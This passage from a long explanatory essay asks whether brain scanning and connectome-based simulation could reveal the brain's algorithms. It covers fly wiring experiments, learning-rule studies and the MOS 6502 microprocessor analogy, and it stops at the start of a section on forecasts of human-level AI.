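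About two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers in Seattle made the point with a joke experiment, described in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). They used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to control a virtual fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one.

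A worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned to walk, and the connectome only supplied it with a rich enough set of changing signals. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

The experiment shows that the walking can't count as evidence for the connectome, but it doesn't show that Eon's fly is as meaningless as the "sphinx". In Eon's model, sugar neurons activate a feeding neuron through wiring that matches the animal's, and experimenters have confirmed many of the steps. To find out what the wiring contributes, a modeller has to change it and leave the rest of the system alone.

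### Scrambling the wiring

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues tested a network built from a wiring map of a female fly that includes the nerve cord. They kept the settings from Shiu's model and did no training. Before putting the network in a body, they chose 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew and wrote down what would count as a pass. They also ran each test on a scrambled network, in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. A pathway passed only if it worked with the real wiring and failed with the scrambled wiring.

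Seven of the 15 pathways passed, including the sugar pathway and the one that warns of a looming object. In general, a pathway passed if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target. Weaker pathways could not bring a silent simulated neuron to its threshold, whereas neurons in a living fly are already active and need less input to fire.

Two of the passes are doubtful. The neuron DNa02 turns a walking fly towards the side the neuron is on. In the model, it increased the drive to the legs on that side, which counted as a pass, but a stronger drive on one side turns the simulated body away from that side. When Minnick and colleagues added random background activity, DNa02 reduced the drive to those legs, as it does in real flies, though the effect just missed their threshold. The wiring was the same in both cases, so whether the model steered the right way depended on activity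 that a structural scan doesn't show.

Some failures pointed to particular gaps. The neuron that triggers an escape jump excites the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through electrical synapses, which the map leaves out. When Minnick and colleagues added the missing connection by hand, the pathway worked. The smell pathway was instead too active. In a live fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that store associations with smells. In the model it activated 68 per cent, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The model gave realistic numbers only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength.

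They then put the network in a body, among obstacles and odour sources. The fly reached 95 per cent of the sources, compared with 18 per cent for a fly with scrambled wiring. On its face, this is the strongest evidence so far that an untrained connectome can produce complex behaviour.

A month later Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and found a simpler explanation. The program that linked the network to the legs contained a handwritten rule that slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger. The network supplied only one number, a measure of how attractive the odour was. The fly did no better than a random walk when the rule was switched off. With the number fixed at +1, a fly with a scrambled network found as many odour sources as one with the real network. Scrambling had ruined the original fly's navigation because it made that number too small for the rule to work.

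The rebuild was not exact, as Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, and his intact fly reached only 71 per cent of the sources. Still, he found the same contrast between real and scrambled wiring as Minnick and colleagues had, and then removed it by changing one number. Both papers are preprints, so other groups may still find problems with either.

Muñoz Arias also ran the complete maps of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies he built. Both flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted when a leg was pushed. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which he replaced the muscles with different motors or artificial muscles, so it seems to depend more on the wiring than on the mechanics. Single legs could produce a rhythm, but only in a model that ignores individual spikes. Neither fly could coordinate its six legs, and neither could stay upright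 in the air without a trained controller. Coordination may depend on synaptic strengths, electrical synapses or neuromodulators, but the failure could also come from faults in the simulated bodies.

When he scrambled the wiring by swapping partners only among neurons of the same type, feeding still worked. When he swapped partners more widely or shuffled the synapse counts, it mostly failed. For feeding, then, the map needs to show which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but which individual cells connect hardly matters. His models of the two flies also differed on several behaviours. For instance, only the male's model signalled a take-off when an object loomed. Part of the reason is that one side of the female's visual system is incompletely labelled.

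### Predicting activity without a map

Other modellers train artificial networks on recordings of neural activity instead of using wiring diagrams. In 2025, Wang and colleagues described the largest published example for the mouse, a foundation model (a general model that researchers train once and then adapt). They trained it on the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice watching films. With a little extra data, the model could predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse, even to kinds of image that were not in its training data, such as moving dots. The Enigma Project at Stanford aims to build larger foundation models of the brain.

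ZAPBench, a zebrafish benchmark, sets a harder task. It contains about two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval fish. Models must use a stretch of this activity to predict roughly the next half minute. The first models tested did not use wiring data, but the project is also mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain. Modellers will eventually be able to add this map to an existing method and see whether the predictions improve.

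There is already some reason to expect wiring diagrams to improve predictions. The fly motion model performed much worse without its detailed wiring. In simulations by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, a connectome made it possible to predict the activity of many neurons from recordings of a few. In both cases, though, the modellers had few recordings or none. With enough recordings, a network may learn everything it needs for prediction from activity alone, and the wiring diagram would then add little. Wiring should help most with questions that can't be answered from ordinary recordings, such as what happens when an experimenter silences one type of cell.

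In the mouse, recordings and wiring contain some of the same information. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in one mouse's visual cortex before slicing the tissue. Ding and colleagues (2025) used these data to show that neurons that respond to similar features, such as edges at the same angle, are more likely to connect. This held after they accounted for how close the cells' fibres run, so the effect is not just due to nearby neurons responding to similar features. It also held between neurons in different layers and areas.

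This rule might let researchers guess what an unrecorded neuron responds to from the neurons it connects with. But it is only a tendency, and many neurons with similar responses don't connect. The scanning argument also depends on predicting responses from wiring, whereas Ding and colleagues used responses they already knew, partly from a model trained on recordings, to explain the wiring.

### A mouse cortex without a connectome

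In late 2025 an American and Japanese team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a supercomputer in Japan. According to SciTechDaily, the model has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It is far more detailed than the fly models because it represents each neuron's branches and the flow of electricity across its membranes.

The model's 26 billion synapses can't be copied from a real animal, because nobody has traced the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. The team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of pathways between brain regions. These databases record what kinds of neuron a region contains and where its fibres usually go, but not which of 10 million neurons connect to each other.

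SciTechDaily reports that the digital cortex behaves like a real one, but it describes no test against a living mouse. One of the researchers fairly calls the work a technical milestone. That simulation and the Chinese one, which has 86 billion simplified neurons, show that computers can run networks of this size whether or not the wiring is right. A neuron count is therefore a very poor measure of how much of a brain's software a model contains.

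### From flies to cortex

Wiring diagrams give the best predictions for small circuits that have a known function and whose cells are much the same in every individual, such as the fly's taste, motion and compass circuits and the zebrafish's eye-movement circuit. These features make modelling easier, but cortical circuits are larger, their functions are less well known, and their cells vary more between individuals.

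Standard cell types matter because they reduce the number of unknowns. Lappalainen and colleagues could fit 734 numbers instead of a million because they assumed cells of one type behave alike. When they merged their types into broad excitatory and inhibitory groups, the model did no better than one with random settings. The mouse cortex has distinguishable types too, but a cell's type is a weaker guide to what it does. Two excitatory neurons of the same type may respond most strongly to edges at different angles, and they tend to connect to different partners. Swapping partners within a type left the fly's feeding intact, but in the mouse it would erase the pattern Ding and colleagues found.

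Learning makes the difference larger. Mineault points out that wiring that is similar from fly to fly determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A modeller of the cortex therefore needs the synapse strengths of an individual animal, not an average one, and may be able to estimate them from synapse size. Such estimates could help a lot. In a simulation by Lappalainen and colleagues, knowing only which neurons connect gave accurate predictions when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but poor ones when 80 per cent did. With even rough estimates of strength, the predictions were accurate at every density. However, the simulated networks were small and only recognised handwritten digits.

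The lack of a known task is the hardest gap to fill. A modeller could train a network with the wiring of visual cortex to recognise objects or predict the next frame of a film, but nobody can specify an equivalent task for the areas people use to plan. A modeller might try a very general goal for those areas, such as predicting the next sensory input. Training on a general goal can produce many abilities, as it has in language models. But the versions of the fly model with the wrong T4c cells also did well on their task, so good performance would not prove that a network works as the cortex does.

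The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. An accurate emulation of a fly would strongly support the third premise in animals whose neurons experimenters can recognise from one individual to the next. The visual cortex of the mouse would be a better guide to the human brain. Researchers could give two models the same recordings from one animal, give only one model the wiring, and compare how well each predicts the activity of neurons withheld from both. The MICrONS sample makes a first version of this test possible, though only for the small share of its neurons that people have proofread.

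## Whether a copied brain would reveal its algorithm

Suppose the third premise holds, and a laboratory has a scan good enough to build an accurate copy of a brain. The fourth premise is that researchers could then either find the brain's algorithm in the data or run the copy without knowing it. AI developers would mostly want to know how the brain learns, because they could use a learning procedure on another machine with new material. But a scan shows the brain at only one moment, while learning is a change over time.

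### What synapse sizes reveal

A single image can't show how a synapse reached its present strength. Suppose a synapse's strength has risen from 1 to 1.6. It may have gained 0.2 on each of three occasions when the two cells it connects fired together, as in Hebbian learning. Or it may have gained 0.3 on each of two occasions when the cells fired together and the animal also received a reward. The image would be the same in both cases, even though the first rule leads an animal to learn patterns that occur often and the second leads it to learn what brings rewards.

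Anatomists can learn more by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes, and the receiving cell's activity has been much the same at each. If a synapse's size depends only on this shared history, the two should be the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

Bartol and colleagues (2015) found a small number of such pairs in an electron microscope scan of rat hippocampus. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size. From the small differences that remained, the team calculated that synapses there come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, so each could store about 4.7 bits. If each of a human brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored that much, together they would hold about 59 terabytes, over two million times Kurzweil's figure for the brain's inborn design. The team also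 calculated that synapses would have to average their activity over several minutes to reach this precision, because they transmit signals unreliably. The scan of dead tissue therefore provided useful information about the learning rule.

Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) studied many more synapses, between neurons in the upper layers of mouse visual cortex, and got a different result. Synapse sizes fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. Two synapses between the same pair of cells usually belonged to the same group, but their sizes within that group did not match. Learning may therefore switch these synapses between two states, with the finer variation coming from random drift. That would be quite unlike the training of an artificial network, which adjusts each connection by tiny amounts.

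However, Bartol's pairs shared a dendrite, whereas the pairs in visual cortex could be on different branches of the receiving cell. If conditions differ between branches, learning could explain some of the apparent drift.

A scan reveals more when experimenters know what the neurons were doing before the animal died. Uytiepo and colleagues (featured in the Carboncopies Foundation's journal club, 2025) marked neurons in the mouse hippocampus that were active while the animals learned an association, then imaged the tissue with an electron microscope. The marked neurons were not much more likely to connect to each other than to other neurons, although a simple Hebbian account suggests they should have been. They had gained connections through axon swellings that each contact several cells, whether or not those cells had also been active. Some individual synapses had also grown, but only for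 certain inputs and in certain places.

Without the markers, the researchers would have seen the same swellings but could not have linked them to learning.

### Two rules in one neuron

Observing a learning rule directly requires following synapses in a living animal as it learns. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) did this in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement task. They recorded when individual synapses were active and looked for what predicted which ones would grow stronger.

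The neurons the researchers studied have two sets of dendrites. On the apical dendrites, which rise towards the surface of the cortex, synapses grew stronger if they had been active at the same time as their neighbours. On the basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body, synapses grew stronger if they had been active when the cell fired. When the researchers blocked the cell's firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones were unaffected.

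A single neuron uses at least two learning rules. A scan shows which dendrite a synapse sits on, but an ordinary connectome does not show that the rule differs between dendrites. A researcher who found one rule and applied it to the whole cell would therefore get a wrong model. Bostrom's guess that two or three rules might be enough could still be right, since neurons throughout the cortex may use the same pair.

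Experiments in the hippocampus have revealed another rule, which works over much longer times. In the usual laboratory version of Hebbian learning, two cells must fire within tens of milliseconds of each other. Bittner and colleagues reported in 2017 that one strong, prolonged electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds earlier or later. A mouse's neuron can start to respond to a particular place after very few visits, sometimes only one.

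Francioni and colleagues, in a preprint first posted in 2023, looked for something closer to backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for each connection. They had mice turn a pattern on a screen using the activity of a few cortical neurons. Some of these neurons turned the pattern towards the target and others turned it away. Signals in the neurons' apical dendrites carried information about reward and error, and their sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. If other laboratories confirm this, the cortex may send different feedback to individual neurons, as backpropagation does. The experimenters could see this only because they had chosen each neuron's effect on the pattern in advance and recorded from the neurons during learning.

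### Working out a rule from data

Nayebi and colleagues (2020) asked which measurements would be enough to identify a learning rule. They used artificial networks because the learning rule in each one is known. They trained many networks under several rules and collected summary statistics on the connection strengths and activity. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to identify the rule from those statistics. It did well even on kinds of network absent from its training data.

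When the measurements were noisy or covered only part of the network, statistics on activity identified the rule more reliably than statistics on connection strengths. This is a problem for the argument from scanning, because a connectome gives connection strengths at best. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that recordings from several hundred neurons, repeated over the course of learning, may be a good basis for identifying a rule. Laboratories can already make such recordings.

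A classifier can only choose between rules that somebody has already thought of. Mehta and colleagues (2024) used a more open method, which writes the change in a synapse's strength as a sum of many possible terms. A simplified version looks like this:

Δw = a·xy + b·xr + c·w + …

Here x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, r is the reward and w is the synapse's current strength. If a is the only nonzero coefficient, the rule is Hebbian. If c is negative, the synapse weakens by itself. A computer searches for the coefficients that best reproduce what an animal did over a whole experiment. In simulations, the method recovered known rules. When applied to fruit flies learning about uncertain rewards, it found a term for active forgetting that improved on the predictions of earlier models.

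As a mouse runs through a room repeatedly, the spot at which a given neuron in its hippocampus responds tends to shift. Madar and colleagues (2025) simulated this shift under two candidate learning rules. The slower rule, which Bittner and colleagues had described, matched the recordings better than the millisecond rule.

All these studies used records of change as evidence. A connectome could still help by showing which cells the signals pass between, which would reduce the number of unknowns. In simulations by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, it did this for neurons' missing settings.

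### A prize for reading one memory

Reading a memory from a connectome is a different task from finding the rule that stored it. Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists run by Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to the first group to read a "non-trivial" memory using only a static map of synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *The Brain Preservation Foundation*. A group might train mice to fear one of several tones and then try to work out from a mouse's synapses which tone it had learned to fear.

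The organisers want to persuade people that current brain preservation methods may already keep memories intact. In an earlier plan, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) proposed four prizes of $25,000 a year for ten years, and described a preserved brain as a time capsule that only the science of the 22nd century could open.

Carboncopies Foundation's *Nominations for the 2025 Memory Decoding Prize* (2025) announced a discussion of papers that might deserve an award that November. But the $100,000 was still on offer when experts discussed the challenge at the Society for Neuroscience's 2025 conference, according to the host of the podcast Brain Inspired. The obstacles they discussed included proofreading and the lack of an agreed definition of a memory, let alone a non-trivial one. The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections* lists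 Januszewski, Dorkenwald and Payne among the panelists. Between them, they have worked on most of the leading methods for making connectomes.

Trying to read a bird's song from its connectome, as Sebastian Seung suggested in 2009, would be a good test of whether a brain's wiring reveals what it stores. In a songbird's brain, certain neurons fire one after another in a fixed order during the song. If each group fires because the previous one excites it, a connectome of that region should reveal the order. The proposal depends on a theory of how the song is stored, and we have no equally specific theory for most human memories.

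If someone wins the prize, that will be good evidence that synapses hold particular memories in a form that people can read. It won't directly reveal the learning rule, because people could read a memory without knowing how the brain stored it, just as they can open a file without knowing how the program that saved it works. But researchers could narrow down the rule by scanning many animals that had learned different, known things, since the scans would show what the rule does to synapses.

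### A games chip as a test animal

The data may not be the only obstacle. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had already removed the casing of such a chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring between its 3,510 transistors, partly by software and partly by hand. Because engineers know how a transistor behaves, this "connectome" was enough to build a simulation that runs the original games.

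Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 included some that stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors perform small general operations, such as adding two binary digits, which that game happened to need as it started. A neuroscientist who saw only the effect of disabling them might wrongly conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

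The other methods were just as misleading. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they did not directly set it. Averaging the activity over small areas of the chip produced rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, they did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these findings don't explain how the chip fetches and carries out an instruction.

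"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concluded that neuroscience's current methods may fail to explain a brain no matter how much data neuroscientists collect, and suggested testing new methods on microprocessors first.

Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from chips to brains. The brain evolved, while a small team designed the chip in a few years, and a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But in several ways the chip should have been easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenters could measure or change anything in it.

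The choice of behaviour made the task harder. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so the study covered only their start-up, and starting any game involves many operations at once. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" notes that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating the same sum. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one operation in this way, though they rarely succeed completely.

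A more serious objection is that a processor is built to run any program. The instructions for Donkey Kong are on the game cartridge, so nobody should expect to find the game in the processor's transistors. But an animal's skills are in the same tissue as its wiring, and many of its neurons have particular jobs, which is why biologists learned so much about the worm's sense of touch by killing single neurons.

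The best explanation of a neural circuit so far, that of the fly's compass, started from a theory that experimenters could test. Jonas and Kording agree that testing the right hypothesis would be fairly easy. Thinking of that hypothesis is hard because so many models of a brain are possible. Neuroscientists have not agreed on one for the cortex.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued in October 2011 that this difficulty would grow. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which slows them down, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake* quotes their reason for expecting it to affect brain research: evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. In a passage quoted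 in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they add that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

According to a passage in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a perfect anatomical map of the brain probably wouldn't help much. The passage gives the example of simulating a bird in flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy because the diagram doesn't show how everything works together.

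Kurzweil (2011) answered the following week in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking, and repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify every circuit separately. He also held that a system's principles can be much simpler than its parts. Modeling a single transistor accurately takes complicated physics, but a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers is easy to describe. Kurzweil thought that a region of the brain might likewise be simpler to model than one of its neurons.

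The multiplying circuit is easy to describe because engineers built it to do something they could already define, and kept the messy physics from interfering. Nothing in evolution required the brain's levels to be so separate. Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* describes a 2013 review of Kurzweil's next book in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch also objected that brains are not built of identical blocks.

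However, Allen and Greaves did not show that more detail in the brain means more principles behind it. The discovery of thousands of cell types in the mouse brain fits their prediction, but many of those types may be variations that make little difference to the algorithm. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) points out that Allen gave too little evidence to judge whether progress is too slow, and that deciding this would require a measure of progress in brain science.

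### A hundred lines and millions of weights

The two sides may have been talking about different things. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Even with access to every weight, nobody can usefully explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

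They explain the difference by how much each description can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to reduce good play in Go to a short list of rules and have largely failed, because each added rule still leaves many situations uncovered. Knowledge of the world is similarly hard to compress. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and she could not have worked this out from any principle. People know something like 30,000 categories of object. Even a network that only sorts photographs into categories can't easily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and no one can make sense of those.

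Lillicrap and Kording therefore think that a trained network can be described compactly by its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and its learning rule, and they expect the same of brains. If they are right, Allen and Greaves were right about the adult brain, and Kurzweil may still be right about the recipe that produces it.

An AI developer would want to know how the brain learns. Lillicrap and Kording ask the reader to imagine giving a trained network to someone who doesn't know how it learned. The network would do its one task, but its new owner would struggle to adapt it to anything else. A laboratory with a perfect scan of an adult brain would be in much the same position.

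| Part of the recipe | In an image-recognition network | What a structural scan shows | What the scan leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers and how they connect | Which types of cell connect, and where | Which connections are inborn and which are learned |
| Objective | Fewer wrong labels | The paths of reward and other feedback signals | What makes those signals rise or fall |
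| Learning rule | Backpropagation | Synapse sizes at one moment | How activity changes them |

Scanning is best at showing the architecture. Lillicrap and Kording advise connectome makers to look for large-scale anatomy and recurring patterns of connection, which are probably inborn, and to worry less about exactly which cell contacts which. Scans of several young animals would help separate inborn structure from learned structure.

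The analogy assumes that experience supplies most of what a brain contains, which is more plausible for the human cortex than for a fly's brain. But the parts of the human brain that generate drives and rewards may depend more on inborn wiring, as a fly's brain does, so the human objective could take far longer to write down than one written by an engineer.

Researchers have also had some success at reading trained networks since 2019. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network memorises its examples for a long time and then quite suddenly learns to handle new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, which suggests that it has replaced a memorised list with a procedure. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure in one such network, which had learned to add numbers that wrap round like the hours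 on a clock. It represented the numbers as angles and added them by rotation. So people have extracted a complete algorithm from a set of weights, but the network was tiny and the researchers had chosen the sum it was doing.

Progress with large language models has been much patchier. Researchers can measure and change anything inside them and replay their training, but *Mechanistic Indicators* still calls the study of their inner workings "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results and no agreed framework. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* raised the same problem in 2015 for the artificial networks of the time. It expressed hope that working on them would clarify what neuroscientists mean by understanding, but no expectation that this work would show directly how brains work.

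### Copying without understanding

People who want to run a copy can reply that they don't need to understand it. Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that a detailed enough model of a scanned brain would think even if nobody knew how. Cannon hoped that functional MRI would supply the information about brain activity that Allen had said was missing, but functional MRI is far too coarse to show the activity of single neurons.

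Sandberg and Bostrom set out a more careful version in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. In their view, a copyist needs a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a particular brain, such as which cells connect and how strongly. The copyist also needs a set of local rules for calculating each part's next state from its present state and inputs. If a computer applies these rules to every part repeatedly, the brain's behaviour should follow, even if nobody knows why a piece of cortex has the layout it does.

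The games chip shows that the method can work. The enthusiasts' simulation ran Donkey Kong because it had the right wiring and a correct model of a transistor. It would have run the game even if the enthusiasts had never heard of instructions or registers.

Anyone copying a brain has to decide which parts to model. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum effects. The table shows five of these levels, with the computing power they estimated each would need to run a human brain in real time.

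| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Spikes and the strengths of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Currents across the membrane in each section of a neuron | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | Also the forms that proteins take as they interact | 10²⁷ |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

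Most experts at a workshop that preceded the roadmap thought one of the first three levels in the table would be enough. Even within that range, the required computing power varies by a factor of ten million. Existing models of flies are mostly at the first level.

Allen also had an answer to the roadmap. In AI Impacts' summary, he accepts that copying a brain is one way to get the software but says that a good scan still has to be combined with an understanding of how the parts behave, which is scarce and isn't growing exponentially. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the roadmap also accepts that the copyist has to understand the parts and denies only that anyone has to understand the whole.

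A working copy also has to learn. With fixed synapses, it might respond sensibly for a while, but it could not form lasting memories, much like a person who has lost the hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues write that an emulation has to capture how the brain's structure and function change over time. So somebody has to program the rules by which synapses change before the copy will work properly. Running the copy could reveal those rules only if the model were detailed enough for them to emerge from simulated chemistry. Such a model would belong to at least the third level in the table, which takes ten million times as much computation as a spiking network.

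The rule for a single synapse is also only part of the algorithm. Knowing that apical synapses strengthen along with their neighbours does not explain what the cortex gains from this, or why it helps a mouse learn a movement.

### Experiments on a running copy

A working copy would give researchers a far better subject for experiments than any animal. They could record every spike in every neuron for as long as they liked, which no instrument can yet do for a whole living brain. They could silence any group of cells, see what changed and then restore them. They could also save the copy's state and run it again with a single difference to find out exactly what that difference caused. To study learning, they could teach one copy a word, leave an identical one untaught, and compare all their synapses, a comparison that in an animal would require a scan that kills it.

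Jonas and Kording had almost all of these advantages with their chip, and people who study language models have them now. A copied brain would end the shortage of data, but researchers would still lack a theory to explain it. Interpreting the copy could still take decades, though researchers could test their theories much faster.

A copied brain would also allow a more practical test. Jonas and Kording discuss a definition of understanding in which a researcher understands a brain region when she can replace it with an artificial part that does the same job. With a copy, she could swap in a simpler version of one region and see at once whether the rest still worked. She could repeat this, stripping away details until an ability failed, and end up with a much smaller program. That program might be nearly as useful to an AI developer as the algorithm, even if nobody could fully explain it.

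However, someone who only wants ideas for AI doesn't have to wait for a copy. One badly modeled part could ruin a copied brain, while a borrowed idea only has to improve an artificial system, which a developer can test. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network based on what the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found by recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Its layout, in which the same small detectors scan every part of an image, later appeared in AlexNet. Fukushima had no connectome, and later developers trained networks of this kind with backpropagation, regardless of whether the brain uses anything similar.

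Any project to copy a brain would produce many such pieces along the way, including learning rules for particular dendrites, recurring wiring patterns and the paths of the brain's teaching signals. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation could therefore lead first to AI that uses some of the brain's methods but is not a copy of any brain.

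## What brain scanning means for AI forecasts now

The fifth premise requires scanning to supply the software before any other route does. When Bostrom and Kurzweil made their arguments, no other route was clearly working, so forecasters could use brain copying to set a latest plausible date for human-level AI.

### Copying a brain as a last resort

In 2005, it was hard to forecast how long ordinary AI research would take to reach human level, since it might need one more good idea or another century of work. It looked easier to predict when people could copy a brain, because that seemed to need only better microscopes, better models of neurons and faster computers. A forecaster who thought people would copy a brain by 2060 could expect human-level AI by then however badly AI research went, and sooner if another route succeeded first.

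Since nobody could be sure that copying would work by a given year, it is better to treat this limit as a probability. If the two routes succeed or fail independently, then

P(no human-level AI by 2060) = P(AI research fails until 2060) × P(copying fails until 2060)

Suppose a forecaster gives AI research a 50 per cent chance of failing to produce human-level AI by a given date, and brain copying a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 10 per cent, so copying cuts the chance of a longer wait from 50 per cent to 10. If she instead gives AI research a 10 per cent chance of failing and copying a 90 per cent chance, the chance of both failing is 9 per cent, and copying hardly changes her forecast.

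### What the early dates assumed

The dates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation were mainly estimates of when a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough to run a human brain. The estimates were 2019 for a network of simple spiking neurons, 2033 for a model of the currents across each neuron's membrane, and 2044 for a model that also tracks small molecules. They assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, and they did not cover when a scan would be available to run. Even the hardware is behind schedule. Frontier, the first supercomputer in the public rankings to reach the speed the roadmap gave for spiking neurons, did so in 2022 and cost about 600 million dollars.

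The Uncertain Future, a website from about the same time, let visitors enter their own probabilities and used them to calculate when AI might arrive. For one question, visitors estimated when people would understand the brain well enough to build human-level AI modelled on it, assuming no war or other major disruption. They could start from ready-made curves representing other people's views. The site stored these as logarithms, apparently of the number of years after 1950, since reading them that way gives the same dates the site gave for Markram and Kurzweil.

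| Whose view | Basis | Centre of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain project | Computing speeds keep growing exponentially | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | Brain scans become detailed enough to simulate a person | 2029 |
| An IBM and University of Nevada team | They had simulated 8 million neurons, about half a mouse brain, at a tenth of real speed | 2030 |
| Steven Rose, a neurobiologist | The brain also computes through genes, hormones and other processes | 2266 |

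These dates were the website's interpretations. Rose doubted that a computer could hold the brain's software at all, so 2266 means something close to "never". Markram's and IBM's early dates depend on computing power, whereas Rose's objection concerns what a model has to include, which is an issue for the third premise. The drifting chemicals in the worm suggest that his objection has some merit.

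Markram repeated his forecast in a 2009 lecture. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2019 nobody had built one that behaved like a human brain, although computers had become much faster.

### Three recent forecasts

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reported that nobody seemed to have evaluated the field comprehensively since the 2008 roadmap. The institute wanted to revisit emulation because AI was advancing quickly, and it hoped that software based on a human brain would share human values. This reason for copying a brain does not depend on needing the copy to build AI.

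The table compares three newer forecasts of when a whole human brain will first be emulated. Schons predicts the earliest date in his Asimov Press essay. The latest date comes from *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 survey of neuroscientists. The middle date is the median of 173 forecasters in October 2025 on *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

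| Source | Central date | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov Press | Late 2040s | Could take 20 to 50 years longer |
| Metaculus | November 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| *What are memories made of?* | 2125 | 2075 (10% confidence) to 2200 (90%) |

Schons's date depends on several conditions. Somebody first has to emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one would cost tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher. Because nobody will be able to record activity across a whole mammalian brain, modellers would also have to learn to infer it from structure and molecules, a step he calls speculative. His date is close to when a human brain could be mapped if mapping capacity doubles every year, so it leaves little time for delays.

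He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, without reproducing anyone's memories or personality. Such an emulation would be enough for AI, as long as it could think and learn. The neuroscientists may have had a stricter standard in mind, because the survey was about recovering memories from preserved brains. Their median is also rough, because they had to choose from a list of years and the next choice after 2095 was 2125.

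The largest disagreement is about small animals. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years, while the median neuroscientist does not expect even a worm until about 2045. A fly or fish might come first because, according to Schons, the worm is unusually difficult. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, which prevents software from tracking its neurons. If no small animal has been emulated by the mid-2030s, the condition for Schons's human emulation date will not have been met, and that date will no longer apply.

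### The route that arrived first

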